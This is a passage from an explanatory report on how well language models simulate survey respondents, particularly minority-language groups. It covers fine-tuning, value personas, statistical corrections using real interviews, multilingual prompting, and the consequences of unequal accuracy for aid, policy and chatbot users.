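In a simulation like this, the answers generated for a Russian speaker in Estonia would reflect the model's general assumption about Estonia, plus noise. This is an inference, since the study did not test language groups, but nothing in its results suggests that stating a person's first language would have worked better than stating their birthplace or citizenship.

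Part of the failure came from the answer format. Most prompts gave only a numerical range, such as 1 to 5, without saying what the ends meant. When a low number meant agreement, the model often ranked countries in reverse order, most severely on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On a set of 22 questions, labeling the ends of the scale in words raised the median correlation within countries from 0.01 to 0.08. Some of the model's poor performance on individuals therefore came from misreading the scale, although 0.08 is still far below 0.21.

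Larger models seem instead to rely on the persona too heavily, as Suchecki and Florès found with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The two tests also used different traits and questions, so model size may not fully explain the difference. Still, they suggest that one simulation can nearly ignore a line about a minority while another gives it too much weight.

### Group differences in the United States and Canada

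Two North American studies found errors of both kinds. Neither is direct evidence about language, but they show what happens when a prompt names a group. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered seven subjects, including health, crime, politics and values, and the groups differed by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment.

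The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Their answers were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities, than for other people. Depending on the subject, the models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

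A model that does worse than the survey average has made a larger error than compression alone can cause. In the example at the start of this section, using the national average as the estimate for the minority gives an error of 26.4 points, while a model that compresses the difference and estimates 45 percent is off by only 15. To do worse than the average, a model has to get the direction of the difference wrong, exaggerate the difference to more than double its real size, or be wrong about the level for everyone, as in the last row of the table.

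*Population Fidelity* (2026) likewise reports that a baseline giving every demographic group the same central answer was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model and settings. The models still often scored high because most groups' answers lie fairly close to the center.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) suggests that some of the failure comes from getting the overall level of each answer wrong. Neither of the two methods it tested beat the national result in 30 subgroups. But after the researchers removed each answer's average error across the subgroups, the simulated differences between subgroups correlated with the real ones, at 0.54 for one model and 0.83 for another. The models seem to have had some information about how the groups differed, obscured by the errors in overall level. The researchers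 treat this as a hypothesis because they chose subgroups that covered a wide range of differences, which tends to raise correlations.

Wrong levels can't fully explain Ratto's results, though, because the models also failed to reproduce which groups differed most.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center test of "digital twins", simulated respondents that each imitate a real survey participant based on a profile. Errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

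*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), which registered its predictions before the real survey, reported a more favorable result. Its simulated respondents correctly predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four kinds of group it examined. The exception was political ideology. In an earlier trial, the simulation got the direction of the ideological difference right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than expected from guessing.

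This doesn't contradict the other studies, because a simulation can get the direction of a difference right and its size badly wrong. Getting the direction right may be enough for choosing survey questions, but not for estimating what share of a minority supports a policy.

### Why differences vanish or grow

Some of the exaggeration comes from how researchers collect the answers. Suppose a model has learned that 60 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority support a policy, but it always gives the more likely answer. Every simulated member of the majority then supports the policy and every simulated member of the minority opposes it, so a real difference of 30 points becomes 100.

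Always choosing the more likely answer can also erase a difference between groups. If 80 percent of the majority and 55 percent of the minority support a policy, a model that answers this way will show 100 percent support in both groups, and the real difference of 25 percentage points disappears. Even with perfect information about both groups, such a model exaggerates the difference when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50 percent and erases it when they fall on the same side.

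*Necessary for What?* (2026) raises this possibility for Pew's results. Pew drew one answer for each simulated respondent, which can make a group's common attitude look nearly unanimous. Asking for the probability of each answer, as Neruda and colleagues did for Czech voters, should reduce the problem.

The amount of other information in the prompt probably matters too, because a person's answers to earlier questions give the model something to use besides group membership. *Necessary for What?* warns that earlier answers may be less informative about a new question, in which case the response depends more on the demographic profile. A minority-language speaker described only by language and country is an extreme case. The simulated answers will look like the majority's if the model relies on the country, and may look like a caricature of the minority if it relies on the language.

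Models may exaggerate the group differences that people often write about and miss those they rarely write about. Ratto found that models erased differences in access to services and other daily experiences but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions. People publish a great deal about how racial groups vote and much less about how long each group waits for a doctor. For the same reason, a model might simulate Catalan speakers as too uniformly in favor of independence but give them the Spanish average on health care. That prediction is untested here, but it is consistent with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models captured national differences in kissing better than those in talking.

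*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists stereotyping and too little variation between individuals among the distortions it found. A single simulation can therefore make a minority both too different from the majority on average and too uniform. A researcher who looked only at the average might correct the first error and not notice that the simulation had lost the disagreements within the minority.

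### The lack of data to check against

Researchers can measure these errors only where they have real answers from minority-language speakers. The World Values Survey requires a translation only for languages that are the first language of at least 15 percent of a country's people, such as French in Canada. Spanish in the United States falls just below this threshold, with about 13 percent of people speaking it at home. Catalan and Basque in Spain and Welsh in Britain fall well below it.

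National teams can choose whether to translate into smaller languages. Where they don't, interviewers can reach only minority members who are comfortable in the majority language. These people may be younger, better educated or more integrated than the rest, and their opinions may be closer to the majority's. A model that attributes the majority's answers to the minority would then look more accurate than it is.

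Surveys other than the WVS have the same problem. The Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the estimates for Asian adults in one of its large American surveys represent English speakers only. A simulation could match those estimates perfectly and still be wrong about Asian Americans who mainly speak Chinese, Vietnamese or Korean.

Small samples also make a model's errors harder to detect. A national sample of 1,200 people would include about 144 members of a 12 percent minority, giving a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way. For a 5 percent minority, the sampling error would be about 13 points. Researchers could use such a sample to detect a model error of 30 points, but not one of 5. They can combine several years of a survey to get more respondents, although opinions may have changed over that period.

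Kazemi and colleagues came closer than *Mind the Gap* to testing a language group, because they compared GPT-4o's answers in Hausa with those of Nigerians who had taken the survey in Hausa. However, they asked the model to answer as a citizen of Nigeria and did not compare its answers with those of other Nigerians. The model's high error rate in Hausa could therefore mean that its answers leaned toward those of the rest of the country, toward those of Americans, or toward neither.

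The evidence above is indirect for Americans interviewed in Spanish, French-speaking Canadians, speakers of Catalan, Basque or Welsh, and Russian speakers in the Baltic states. It indicates that errors are likely but not their size or direction. Data for a direct test exist for some of these groups. The European Social Survey has a lower threshold for translation, 5 percent, and interviews people in Russian in Estonia and Latvia and in Catalan in Spain.

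A researcher could ask a model about Estonia's Russian speakers in English, Estonian and Russian, with and without naming the group, and compare each set of answers with the group's real answers, those of Estonian speakers and the national average. The model would be understating the difference between the two groups if its simulated answers for Russian speakers were closer to those of Estonian speakers than the real ones are, and exaggerating it if they were further away.

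The test would also need answers from people in Russia, because several countries share Russian and a Russian prompt could produce opinions typical of Russia rather than those of Russian speakers in Estonia. Welsh and Basque are each tied much more clearly to one population, but models are trained on far less text in them. Results for one kind of minority language may therefore not apply well to the other.

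## Correcting simulations with survey data

Researchers can use survey answers to reduce a simulation's errors as well as to find them. They can train the model on past survey results, build personas from real people's answers, or interview a small sample to estimate the simulation's error and then subtract it. All three methods need human answers, which are scarcest for the populations that models tend to simulate worst. Asking the model in several languages needs no human answers, but it serves a different purpose.

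### Fine-tuning on national results

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on examples of one task. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey results to fine-tune seven open models to predict how a country's answers to a survey question divide among the options.

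Each training example asked how someone from a named country would answer a question. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the option letters and calculated their KL divergence from the survey percentages:

loss = Σ P(human) × log( P(human) / P(model) )

In Andorra, for example, 15 percent of people are very interested in politics, 29 percent somewhat, 28 percent not very and 28 percent not at all. If the model assigns these answers probabilities of 5, 80, 10 and 5 percent, the loss is 0.64. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss over thousands of such examples.

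The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions. The researchers then tested the models on other countries, including eight in Africa, and on new questions, mostly about politics. The table shows Jensen-Shannon scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Version and prompt | African countries, familiar questions | African countries, new questions | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained, before fine-tuning | 0.650 | 0.589 | 0.613 |
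| Post-trained, after fine-tuning | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.823 |
| Same, but the prompt names a random country | 0.826 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| Base model, before fine-tuning | 0.768 | 0.759 | 0.765 |
| Base model, after fine-tuning | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.812 |

Fine-tuning raised the post-trained model's average by 0.210, but 0.173 of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general answer surveys. The base model scored 0.765 without fine-tuning, so much of the post-trained model's gain probably undid the overconfidence that post-training had caused.

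Shuffling the answer options lowered the average from 0.823 to 0.782, about as much as naming a random country did. This suggests the model had partly learned where popular answers tend to appear in the list. On a different survey, from Pew, the fine-tuned model identified a country's most common answer only about 56 percent of the time, up from about 46 percent. Its answers still differed less between countries than people's did.

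Training on individual answers instead of national distributions can also remove disagreement within a country. Ziaei fine-tuned Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. Its accuracy on six new questions rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, still below the 63.2 percent it would have scored by always giving each country's most common answer. The spread of its answers fell from 64 to 50 percent of the human level. It kept 70 to 87 percent of the spread in five rich Western countries but only 11 percent in Nigeria, although the training data included Nigerians. When asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents. Actual respondents in Kenya gave an average answer of 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

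Fine-tuning has an advantage for low-resource languages because it does not require answers from the target population, as in the African test. But it helps much less with questions that no one has asked elsewhere. On new questions about African countries, fine-tuning improved the base model only from 0.759 to 0.773. Cao and colleagues tested only English and Chinese prompts, and both languages have plenty of text. The results were slightly worse in Chinese than in English.

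### Personas built from measured values

Age and education are only indirect clues to what someone believes. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) described simulated people by their values instead.

The researchers drew World Values Survey respondents from the target country and took their answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places cultures on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. A language model had written a sentence beginning with "You" for each possible answer. It was instructed to word the sentences so that they would not invite broader inferences. For example, opposing homosexuality should not imply conservative views on everything. The researchers combined each respondent's ten sentences into a persona, asked the model a new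 survey question as that persona, and averaged the resulting probabilities across personas.

They tested 12 models on 35 questions in ten countries. The errors below are averages over the models, as a percentage of the length of the answer scale:

| Population | Country prompt | Demographic persona | Value persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Ghana | 17.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |
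| Jordan | 17.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| All ten countries | 15.4 | 13.8 | 10.8 |

Demographic details had no effect on the error for Ghana, but values reduced it by 30 percent. The difference in error between Ghana and the United Kingdom shrank from 5.7 to 3.5 percentage points. However, an error of 12.1 percent still puts the simulation about 1.1 points off the national average on a scale from 1 to 10.

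Some of the improvement may come from overlap between the personas and the test questions. For example, the personas include how important God is to the person, and one test question is about how important religion is. But the value personas did better than country prompts on most questions, so overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, spreads them out but also tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore adjusted the probability *p* of each answer *r* in a way that keeps the average fixed:

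new probability ∝ *p*^(1/*T*) × e^(*βr*)

A larger *T* spreads the answers more widely, and *β* is set to restore the original average. The researchers chose *T* by comparing the model's answers with human answers to the other questions. The adjusted answers matched the human spread much more closely.

This method needs individual answers from the target population, so it can extend a survey to new questions but can't replace the survey. It could still be useful for a low-resource language, because much of the gain appeared with relatively few personas. A researcher could put the ten questions to a small sample of Hausa speakers and simulate their answers to many other questions. Abels and colleagues tested whole countries with English prompts, so their results don't show how well the method would work for a language group.

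### Subtracting the error found in interviews

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and correct the final estimate. Suppose a model simulates 1,000 people from their demographic traits, and 60 percent of them support a policy. The researchers then interview 100 other people drawn at random from the same population, and have the model simulate those 100 too. In the simulation 60 of them support the policy, but in the interviews only 48 do, so the model overstates support by 12 points. The corrected estimate is:

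60 (simulated average for the 1,000) − 12 (average error for the 100) = 48 percent

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method is algebraically the same as one survey researchers have had since 1976.

In this example, the interviews alone would also have given 48 percent. The simulated answers help when the 100 people happen to be unrepresentative. If only 57 of them supported the policy in the simulation, the sample would probably contain too few likely supporters. With the same 12-point error, the interviews alone would give 45 percent, but the corrected estimate would still be 48 percent.

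The uncertainty comes from both groups:

variance = Var(simulated) / 1,000 + Var(real − simulated) / 100

Suppose the model is right about 70 of the 100 people, counts 21 opponents as supporters and counts 9 supporters as opponents. The variance is then 0.24/1,000 + 0.286/100, and 92 percent of it comes from the 100 interviews. The table shows 95 percent margins of error for this and other cases:

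| Interviews | Simulated answers | Model wrong about | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | – | ±9.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30% of people | ±10.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 30% of people | ±10.5 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 30% of people | ±6.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 16% of people | ±8.1 |

Conducting four times as many interviews reduces the margin of error by almost half, while simulating ten times as many people barely reduces it. With 100 interviews and a model that mispredicts the opinions of 30 percent of people, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the interviews alone. In the last row, the model still overstates support by 12 points, but the correction is more reliable because the model is wrong about fewer individuals.

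Researchers can avoid losing precision by giving the simulation less weight. They multiply every simulated answer by a number between 0 and 1, in both parts of the calculation, and choose the number that makes the variance smallest. In the example with 100 interviews, 1,000 simulated answers and a simulation that is wrong 30 percent of the time, the best weight is about 0.39. It reduces the margin to ±9.0, the same margin that 119 interviews would give without a simulation.

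### What the correction adds to the interviews

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They report bias of 24 to 86 percent without correction and below 5 percent with it. Bias here is relative to the true value, so an estimate of 60 percent when the truth is 48 percent is off by 25 percent. The 24 percent figure comes from a baseline that used no language model. The language-model methods had average errors of 35 to 86 percent, which fell to between 2.8 and 5.4 percent after correction with 100 interviews and the best weight.

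That improvement is weak evidence of the simulation's value, because a random sample of 100 people is unbiased without a model. The best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.30, depending on the question, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the interviews. Precision is a better measure of what the simulation adds. With the best weights, the simulation improved precision as much as 1 to 14 percent more interviews would have. With full weight, as in the 60 − 12 calculation, every method was less precise than the interviews alone.

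Researchers can't use the same human answers to both fine-tune a model and correct its simulations, so they have to divide the answers between the two. With 1,000 answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20 percent for fine-tuning and the rest for correction.

In a larger American test with 83 survey outcomes, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) found that the best language models improved estimates of averages as much as conducting about 3 percent more interviews would. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers gave an improvement equivalent to 7 to 12 percent more interviews. In Europe too, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* found that conventional models predicted individuals' attitudes toward AI better than four language models did.

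Wei and Zhu also give a formula for how much simulated answers add to real interviews. If *r* is the correlation between predicted and real answers, *n* interviews combined with simulated answers are worth about *n* / (1 − *r*²) interviews alone. In the European test of two small models, the highest median correlation within countries was 0.03. At that correlation, 100 interviews plus any number of simulated answers are worth about 100.1 interviews.

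Language models may have an advantage over conventional models, which need earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted Americans' ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people's answers. This advantage could matter most for populations that no one has surveyed, but a model that does this well for Americans may do much worse for Hausa speakers.

The correction is the safest of the three methods for a low-resource language, because a well-chosen weight keeps a poor model from doing much harm to the estimate. If the model is poor, though, researchers might as well use the interviews alone, since the model adds little. The correction also requires demographic data on a larger sample from the same population. It can't repair an unrepresentative sample, such as one that leaves out people who speak only the minority language.

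A correction based on the national average can make a minority's figure less accurate. Suppose the model overstates support by 15 points among the 88 percent who speak the majority language and understates it by 10 points among the other 12 percent. The average overstatement is 12 points, and subtracting that from everyone leaves the majority's figure 3 points too high and the minority's 22 points too low. Krsteski and colleagues found a milder case, in which a correction for the whole population reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. A separate correction for the minority would avoid the problem, but in a survey of 100 people it would rest on only about 12 interviews, and Wei and Zhu warn that corrections based on such small groups are unstable.

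### Asking in several languages

Multilingual prompting needs no survey data. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, asked the same question in English, Chinese and Japanese, each time with a cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", and pooled the answers. On disputed social norms, this raised the diversity of GPT-4o's agree-or-disagree answers from 0.08 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 (all answers the same) to 1 (an even split). Adding a name, a birthplace and a favorite food raised it to 0.25.

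The method also increased diversity in Nepali, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian, but this was tested only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini because the two Llama models performed too poorly in those languages.

The researchers state that their aim is general diversity rather than reproducing a particular culture, and they did not compare the answers with those of any specific population. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, compared multilingual prompting with survey data, but their benchmark was 100 people drawn from the World Values Survey's respondents in all countries combined. Multilingual prompting reduced the KL divergence from 1.39 to 1.06 for one Qwen model and from 1.02 to 0.78 for a Mistral model. Raising the temperature worked better for Mistral, reducing the divergence to 0.71, so some of the benefit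 of multilingual prompting may come from spreading the answers more widely rather than from the languages themselves.

Pooling a model's answers in several languages is a reasonable way to imitate a worldwide sample, but not the speakers of one language. If 90 percent of Shona speakers agree with a statement and the model's answers in three other languages split evenly between agreement and disagreement, the pooled answers are more varied than the real ones but understate agreement by 40 points. Without survey answers from Shona speakers, a researcher could not tell whether the added variety had made the simulation better or worse.

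## Consequences of unequal accuracy

The harm from an inaccurate simulation depends on how people use it. Companies already use simulated respondents to study their customers. For campaigns, governments and aid organizations, there is more evidence of interest and testing than of decisions based on simulations. Most of the harms that critics describe are therefore predictions, some better supported than others.

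### Who uses simulated respondents

The clearest evidence that simulated opinions are in use comes from market research. Simile, an AI company founded by Stanford researchers, publishes endorsements from executives at CVS Health, Suntory Beverages & Food and the Brazilian bank Itaú. The CVS executive says that teams can test and refine ideas before trying them on real customers. These endorsements show that companies use the product, but not that its answers are accurate.

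The polling company Gallup is testing Simile's method on Americans. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel gave in-depth interviews, which were used to build AI agents that predict answers to new questions. Early results were close enough to real answers, particularly on topics related to the interviews, for Gallup to continue. Gallup will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates, but its list of possible uses includes modeling hard-to-reach populations, which are often the groups models have the least information about.

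Political campaigns may use simulated focus groups. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli describes when a party could do so. He says a party should not use them to learn how voters make sense of politics or to decide whether to join an alliance. It could use them to test a message if the decision is easy to reverse and the simulation is close enough to real voters.

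eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to policies such as zoning changes, but it names no government that does so. Aid organizations are testing the idea first. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues, in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, describe SimulacraBench, a 2026 competition organized by UNHCR, UNICEF, the World Bank and others. Teams submit models that predict the answers to four unpublished UN surveys covering 15 countries. The models can't have memorized the answers, and they score better if they are honest about uncertainty. When a model gives an answer a 70 percent chance, it should be right about 70 percent of the time.

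### What professional bodies ask for

The International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a research association, publish the main international code for the research industry (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). It requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas, and how much human oversight there was. They must also disclose gaps in how well their data represent the target population, and any known or suspected bias. Clients must make sure the contractors they hire comply.

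Buyers can also draw on ESOMAR's *20 questions to help buyers of AI-based services* (2025), which cover a seller's experience with AI, including what has worked less well and why. In the United States, Courtright's *Code in Action* applies the Insights Association's code to synthetic participants. Under this reading, researchers should tell buyers when they use synthetic participants, and should not present their answers as equivalent to people's without validation.

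In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research ranks synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). It avoids the term "synthetic sample" because the method involves no sampling. It asks researchers to report how many humans answered (zero in a fully simulated survey), which tasks AI performed and how they validated its output.

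None of this guidance sets a minimum accuracy for each language or group, so a buyer who wants to study Hausa speakers would still have to ask for test results on them.

### A favorable test in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025), one of the more encouraging studies of populations outside the West, compared GPT-4's simulated answers with human ones in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The questions covered sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labor force. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the human ones in all three countries. In *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*, Strategy&, the consulting firm behind the work, raises the possibility that AI could replace people in tests of policy interventions.

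Across all questions, human and simulated answers tended to correlate more weakly for the two Gulf countries. In all three countries, the simulated people were more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones, but this bias was smaller in the Gulf.

A simulation can have a smaller average bias than another but correlate less closely with people's actual opinions. Suppose 20 percent of people support one policy and 80 percent support another. A simulation that returns 35 and 95 percent overstates support for both by 15 points but gets the difference between them right. One that returns 55 and 50 percent is only 2.5 points too high on average, but it ranks the policies in the wrong order. A ministry choosing between the two policies would do better with the first simulation.

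Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are also rich countries where almost everyone is online, so the result may not carry over to Sudan or Yemen. Some of the best evidence for simulation still comes from the United States. QUT, an Australian university, describes a study in *Nature* in which GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 American experiments involving almost 120,000 people.

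### Decisions based on a wrong picture

An organization that relies on a simulation may misjudge what a group needs. In *What do Bots Eat for Breakfast?*, Lau, Becker and Kibuacha (2024) interviewed 1,012 adults in Kenya by telephone, 93 percent of them in Swahili, about food, media use and humanitarian aid. They also had GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama 3.1 model answer the questions as matching personas. The simulated answers had large and unpredictable errors, with few differences between English and Swahili prompts. They also didn't consistently reproduce the link between low education and lack of food, which an aid agency might use to decide whom to help.

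In Swahili, Llama's answers contradicted the personas it was given. In the descriptions, 31 percent of the personas had higher education and 25 percent had manual jobs, but in Llama's answers, 16 percent had higher education and none had manual jobs.

The study comes from GeoPoll, a company that sells the kind of fieldwork that simulations would replace, though it also uses synthetic data to test questionnaires. The telephone survey had a response rate of only 2.7 percent, so the people who answered may differ from other Kenyans in ways that the personas didn't capture.

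In a much larger test, *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The MIT Media Lab reports that the models reproduced broad patterns of life satisfaction but had deep structural biases.

A simulation that understates the differences between groups can misdirect aid even when its overall estimate is accurate. Suppose an agency divides 1,000 food parcels between two groups of equal size, in proportion to need. In one group 20 percent of people lack food, and in the other 40 percent do, so the groups should get 333 and 667 parcels. If a model estimates 28 and 32 percent, its overall figure of 30 percent is right, but the needier group gets only 533 parcels, a fifth fewer than it should.

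MacLennan and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong simulation could send help to the wrong place, but they describe no case of this happening. Whether a simulation does harm also depends on what an agency would use instead. Without a survey, it would have to guess, and its guess could be worse than a poor simulation.

### Fewer surveys of people who are hard to reach

An organization saves more by replacing a survey with a simulation when the survey is expensive. Rothschild and colleagues think simulations are probably less accurate for populations that are more expensive to reach. This is their judgment rather than a measured result, but it fits the larger errors for poorer and less connected countries. If they are right, organizations have the strongest financial incentive to replace surveys where simulations are least accurate.

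Once a survey stops, researchers also lose the answers they need to detect and correct a simulation's errors. So far, large survey organizations have not abandoned fieldwork. The World Bank (2025) calls household surveys indispensable in low- and middle-income countries.

Some objections to simulating opinion would remain even if the simulations were accurate. As eWEEK points out, a policy's legitimacy often depends on whether the people it affects had a say, and even a perfect prediction doesn't give them one. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that if political leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, an artificial picture could start to shape real opinion. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly warns that AI can make it harder to distinguish measuring opinion from manufacturing it.

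This argument is strong for public consultations but weak for market research, which doesn't give respondents a political voice. Existing surveys also leave out many people who speak only a minority language, so replacing a survey with a simulation would not always take away their say.

### Foreign norms in local-language chatbots

People who never use a simulation may still get a chatbot's default answers in their own language. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared such answers with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They asked GPT-4o-mini, in the languages of each country's survey, how justifiable actions such as divorce or tax cheating are, without telling it to answer as a person from that country.

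The model's answers varied by language but matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between WEIRD countries and the rest shrank, while differences within each group tended to grow slightly. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, the answers clustered around the values of WEIRD countries. On bribery and tax cheating, the model's answers were stricter than people's almost everywhere. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

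Vicario and colleagues also report that outside WEIRD countries, the model was more restrictive than local people on subjects like divorce and homosexuality. This is hard to reconcile with the clustering, because WEIRD populations are usually more permissive on these subjects. The direction of the error is therefore unclear. They tested only one small model from 2024.

Users may not adopt foreign norms even if a chatbot's answers reflect them. Vicario and colleagues suggest that such answers could influence public opinion, but they did not test whether anyone's views changed.

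Any influence probably depends on how people use the chatbot. A teenager who spends years asking it about marriage or religion will see many more of its answers on such topics than someone who only uses it to correct emails, who may see none. Direct advice could also have more influence than a slant that users hardly notice.

### Pressure to use a dominant language

If a model works better in English, people who can use English have a reason to switch. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of health questions that concluded it is "Better to Ask in English". However, that study used translated English answers as the standard, so it could count an answer adapted to local practice as an error.

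People who can't switch languages get worse service. Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, describe migrant workers from Myanmar in Thailand who struggled with online translation because of keyboard input problems and unpredictable quality. They also describe a feedback loop in which biased systems reinforce the disadvantages of groups poorly represented in the data.

These examples show why people might switch languages, but not that they use their own language less as a result. The pressure to switch also varies by task. In the Kenyan test, a researcher would have gained little by switching from Swahili to English.

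### Measuring unequal accuracy

Average accuracy can't show whether a model is less accurate for some populations than for others. Jian and colleagues therefore propose a measure of representational equality, which a model achieves when it simulates different populations about equally well, even if those populations give different answers.

They compute an accuracy score for each country, where 1 is a perfect match, and then take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ across countries:

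inequality = σ / μ

A result of 0 means that the model is equally accurate for every country. Because a model can be equally bad everywhere, they also combine inequality with average error:

combined score = √( (1 − μ) × σ / μ )

Lower is better on both measures. The table applies them to three invented models and two countries:

| Model | Accuracy, country T | Accuracy, country U | Mean | Inequality | Combined score |
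|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.051 | 0.106 |

Model B gets a perfect combined score although model C is more accurate for both countries. The score multiplies error by inequality, so any model with zero inequality gets a perfect score, however large its errors. The combined score therefore doesn't fully solve the problem it was designed for.

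Of the nine models tested, GLM-4-9B had the highest mean accuracy (0.739), with an inequality of 0.049. ChatGLM3-6B had the best combined score, with an inequality of 0.029 but a mean accuracy of only about 0.68. A country two standard deviations below the mean would score about 0.67 with GLM-4-9B and 0.64 with ChatGLM3-6B, so GLM-4-9B may be the better choice even for the countries it simulates worst, despite its higher inequality. Reporting the accuracy for the worst-served population alongside the inequality would show this.

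Qwen2.5-72B had the most unequal accuracy of the nine models. When Jian and colleagues asked it in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, it gave freedom a probability of 100 percent, although 90 percent of Jordanians chose security. When asked in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79.2 percent. Across 27 countries, local-language prompts raised accuracy fairly evenly in four models. In four others, accuracy rose mainly for particular language groups, so it improved on average but did not become more equal.

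The measure compares whole countries, so a model could score well while misrepresenting the linguistic minorities in every country. The same formula would work for language groups if researchers had enough survey answers from each.

### Accurate simulation and default answers

Matching local opinion can mean reproducing a majority's prejudice. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user asked for. If someone asks how people in a country would answer a question, the model should give the answer those people would give, however unpleasant. A group campaigning for gay rights needs to know how many people oppose those rights, and a model that understated the figure would mislead the group.

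When a question doesn't specify a population, survey data can't determine how the model should answer. GPT-4o-mini condemned bribery more strongly than most populations did, and few people would want a chatbot to become more tolerant of bribery to match local opinion. Adopting the majority's view could also harm users who belong to a minority that the majority dislikes. For languages spoken in many countries, such as Arabic or Spanish, it isn't clear which country's majority the model should match.

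A low alignment score for a model's default answers shows whose opinions the model resembles, but not that it has made a mistake. Those answers still aren't neutral. If someone asks in Turkish about caring for aging parents and the model answers as if they lived in the United States, the advice may be useless even if the values behind it are defensible.

### The same answer in every language

Users may also want a model to give the same answer in every language. Bui and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it should in medicine. How a drug works doesn't depend on the patient's language, and a different answer in Hindi could endanger someone. But medical guidelines, available treatments and food differ between countries. In one case they cite, a benchmark penalized dietary advice written for Indian women because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

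Researchers asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether they preferred answers adapted to the culture. Anthropologists did, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Medical professionals in the United States leaned slightly toward adaptation, but those in Germany and Spain didn't.

The researchers also had language models answer as these professionals. The models overestimated support for consistency among the medical and language-technology groups and failed to reproduce the differences between countries. A survey of simulated respondents would therefore have misrepresented this dispute.

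The survey covered three rich Western countries and included no patients. Bui and colleagues also found no research on which approach leads to better results for users. Some questions probably need consistent answers and others need adapted ones, but no medical benchmark they reviewed separates the two.

### Control over language data

Some communities that speak low-resource languages do not want outsiders to collect more text in those languages, even though it could improve simulations of their opinions. Māori groups in New Zealand claim collective ownership of data in their language, which they regard as a *taonga*, or treasure. According to Moorkens and Jannet, these groups say Māori should control how such data are created, collected, used and stored, to prevent exploitation by large technology companies. Moorkens and Jannet also cite the criticism that Western discussions too readily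 assume that technology for endangered languages benefits their speakers.

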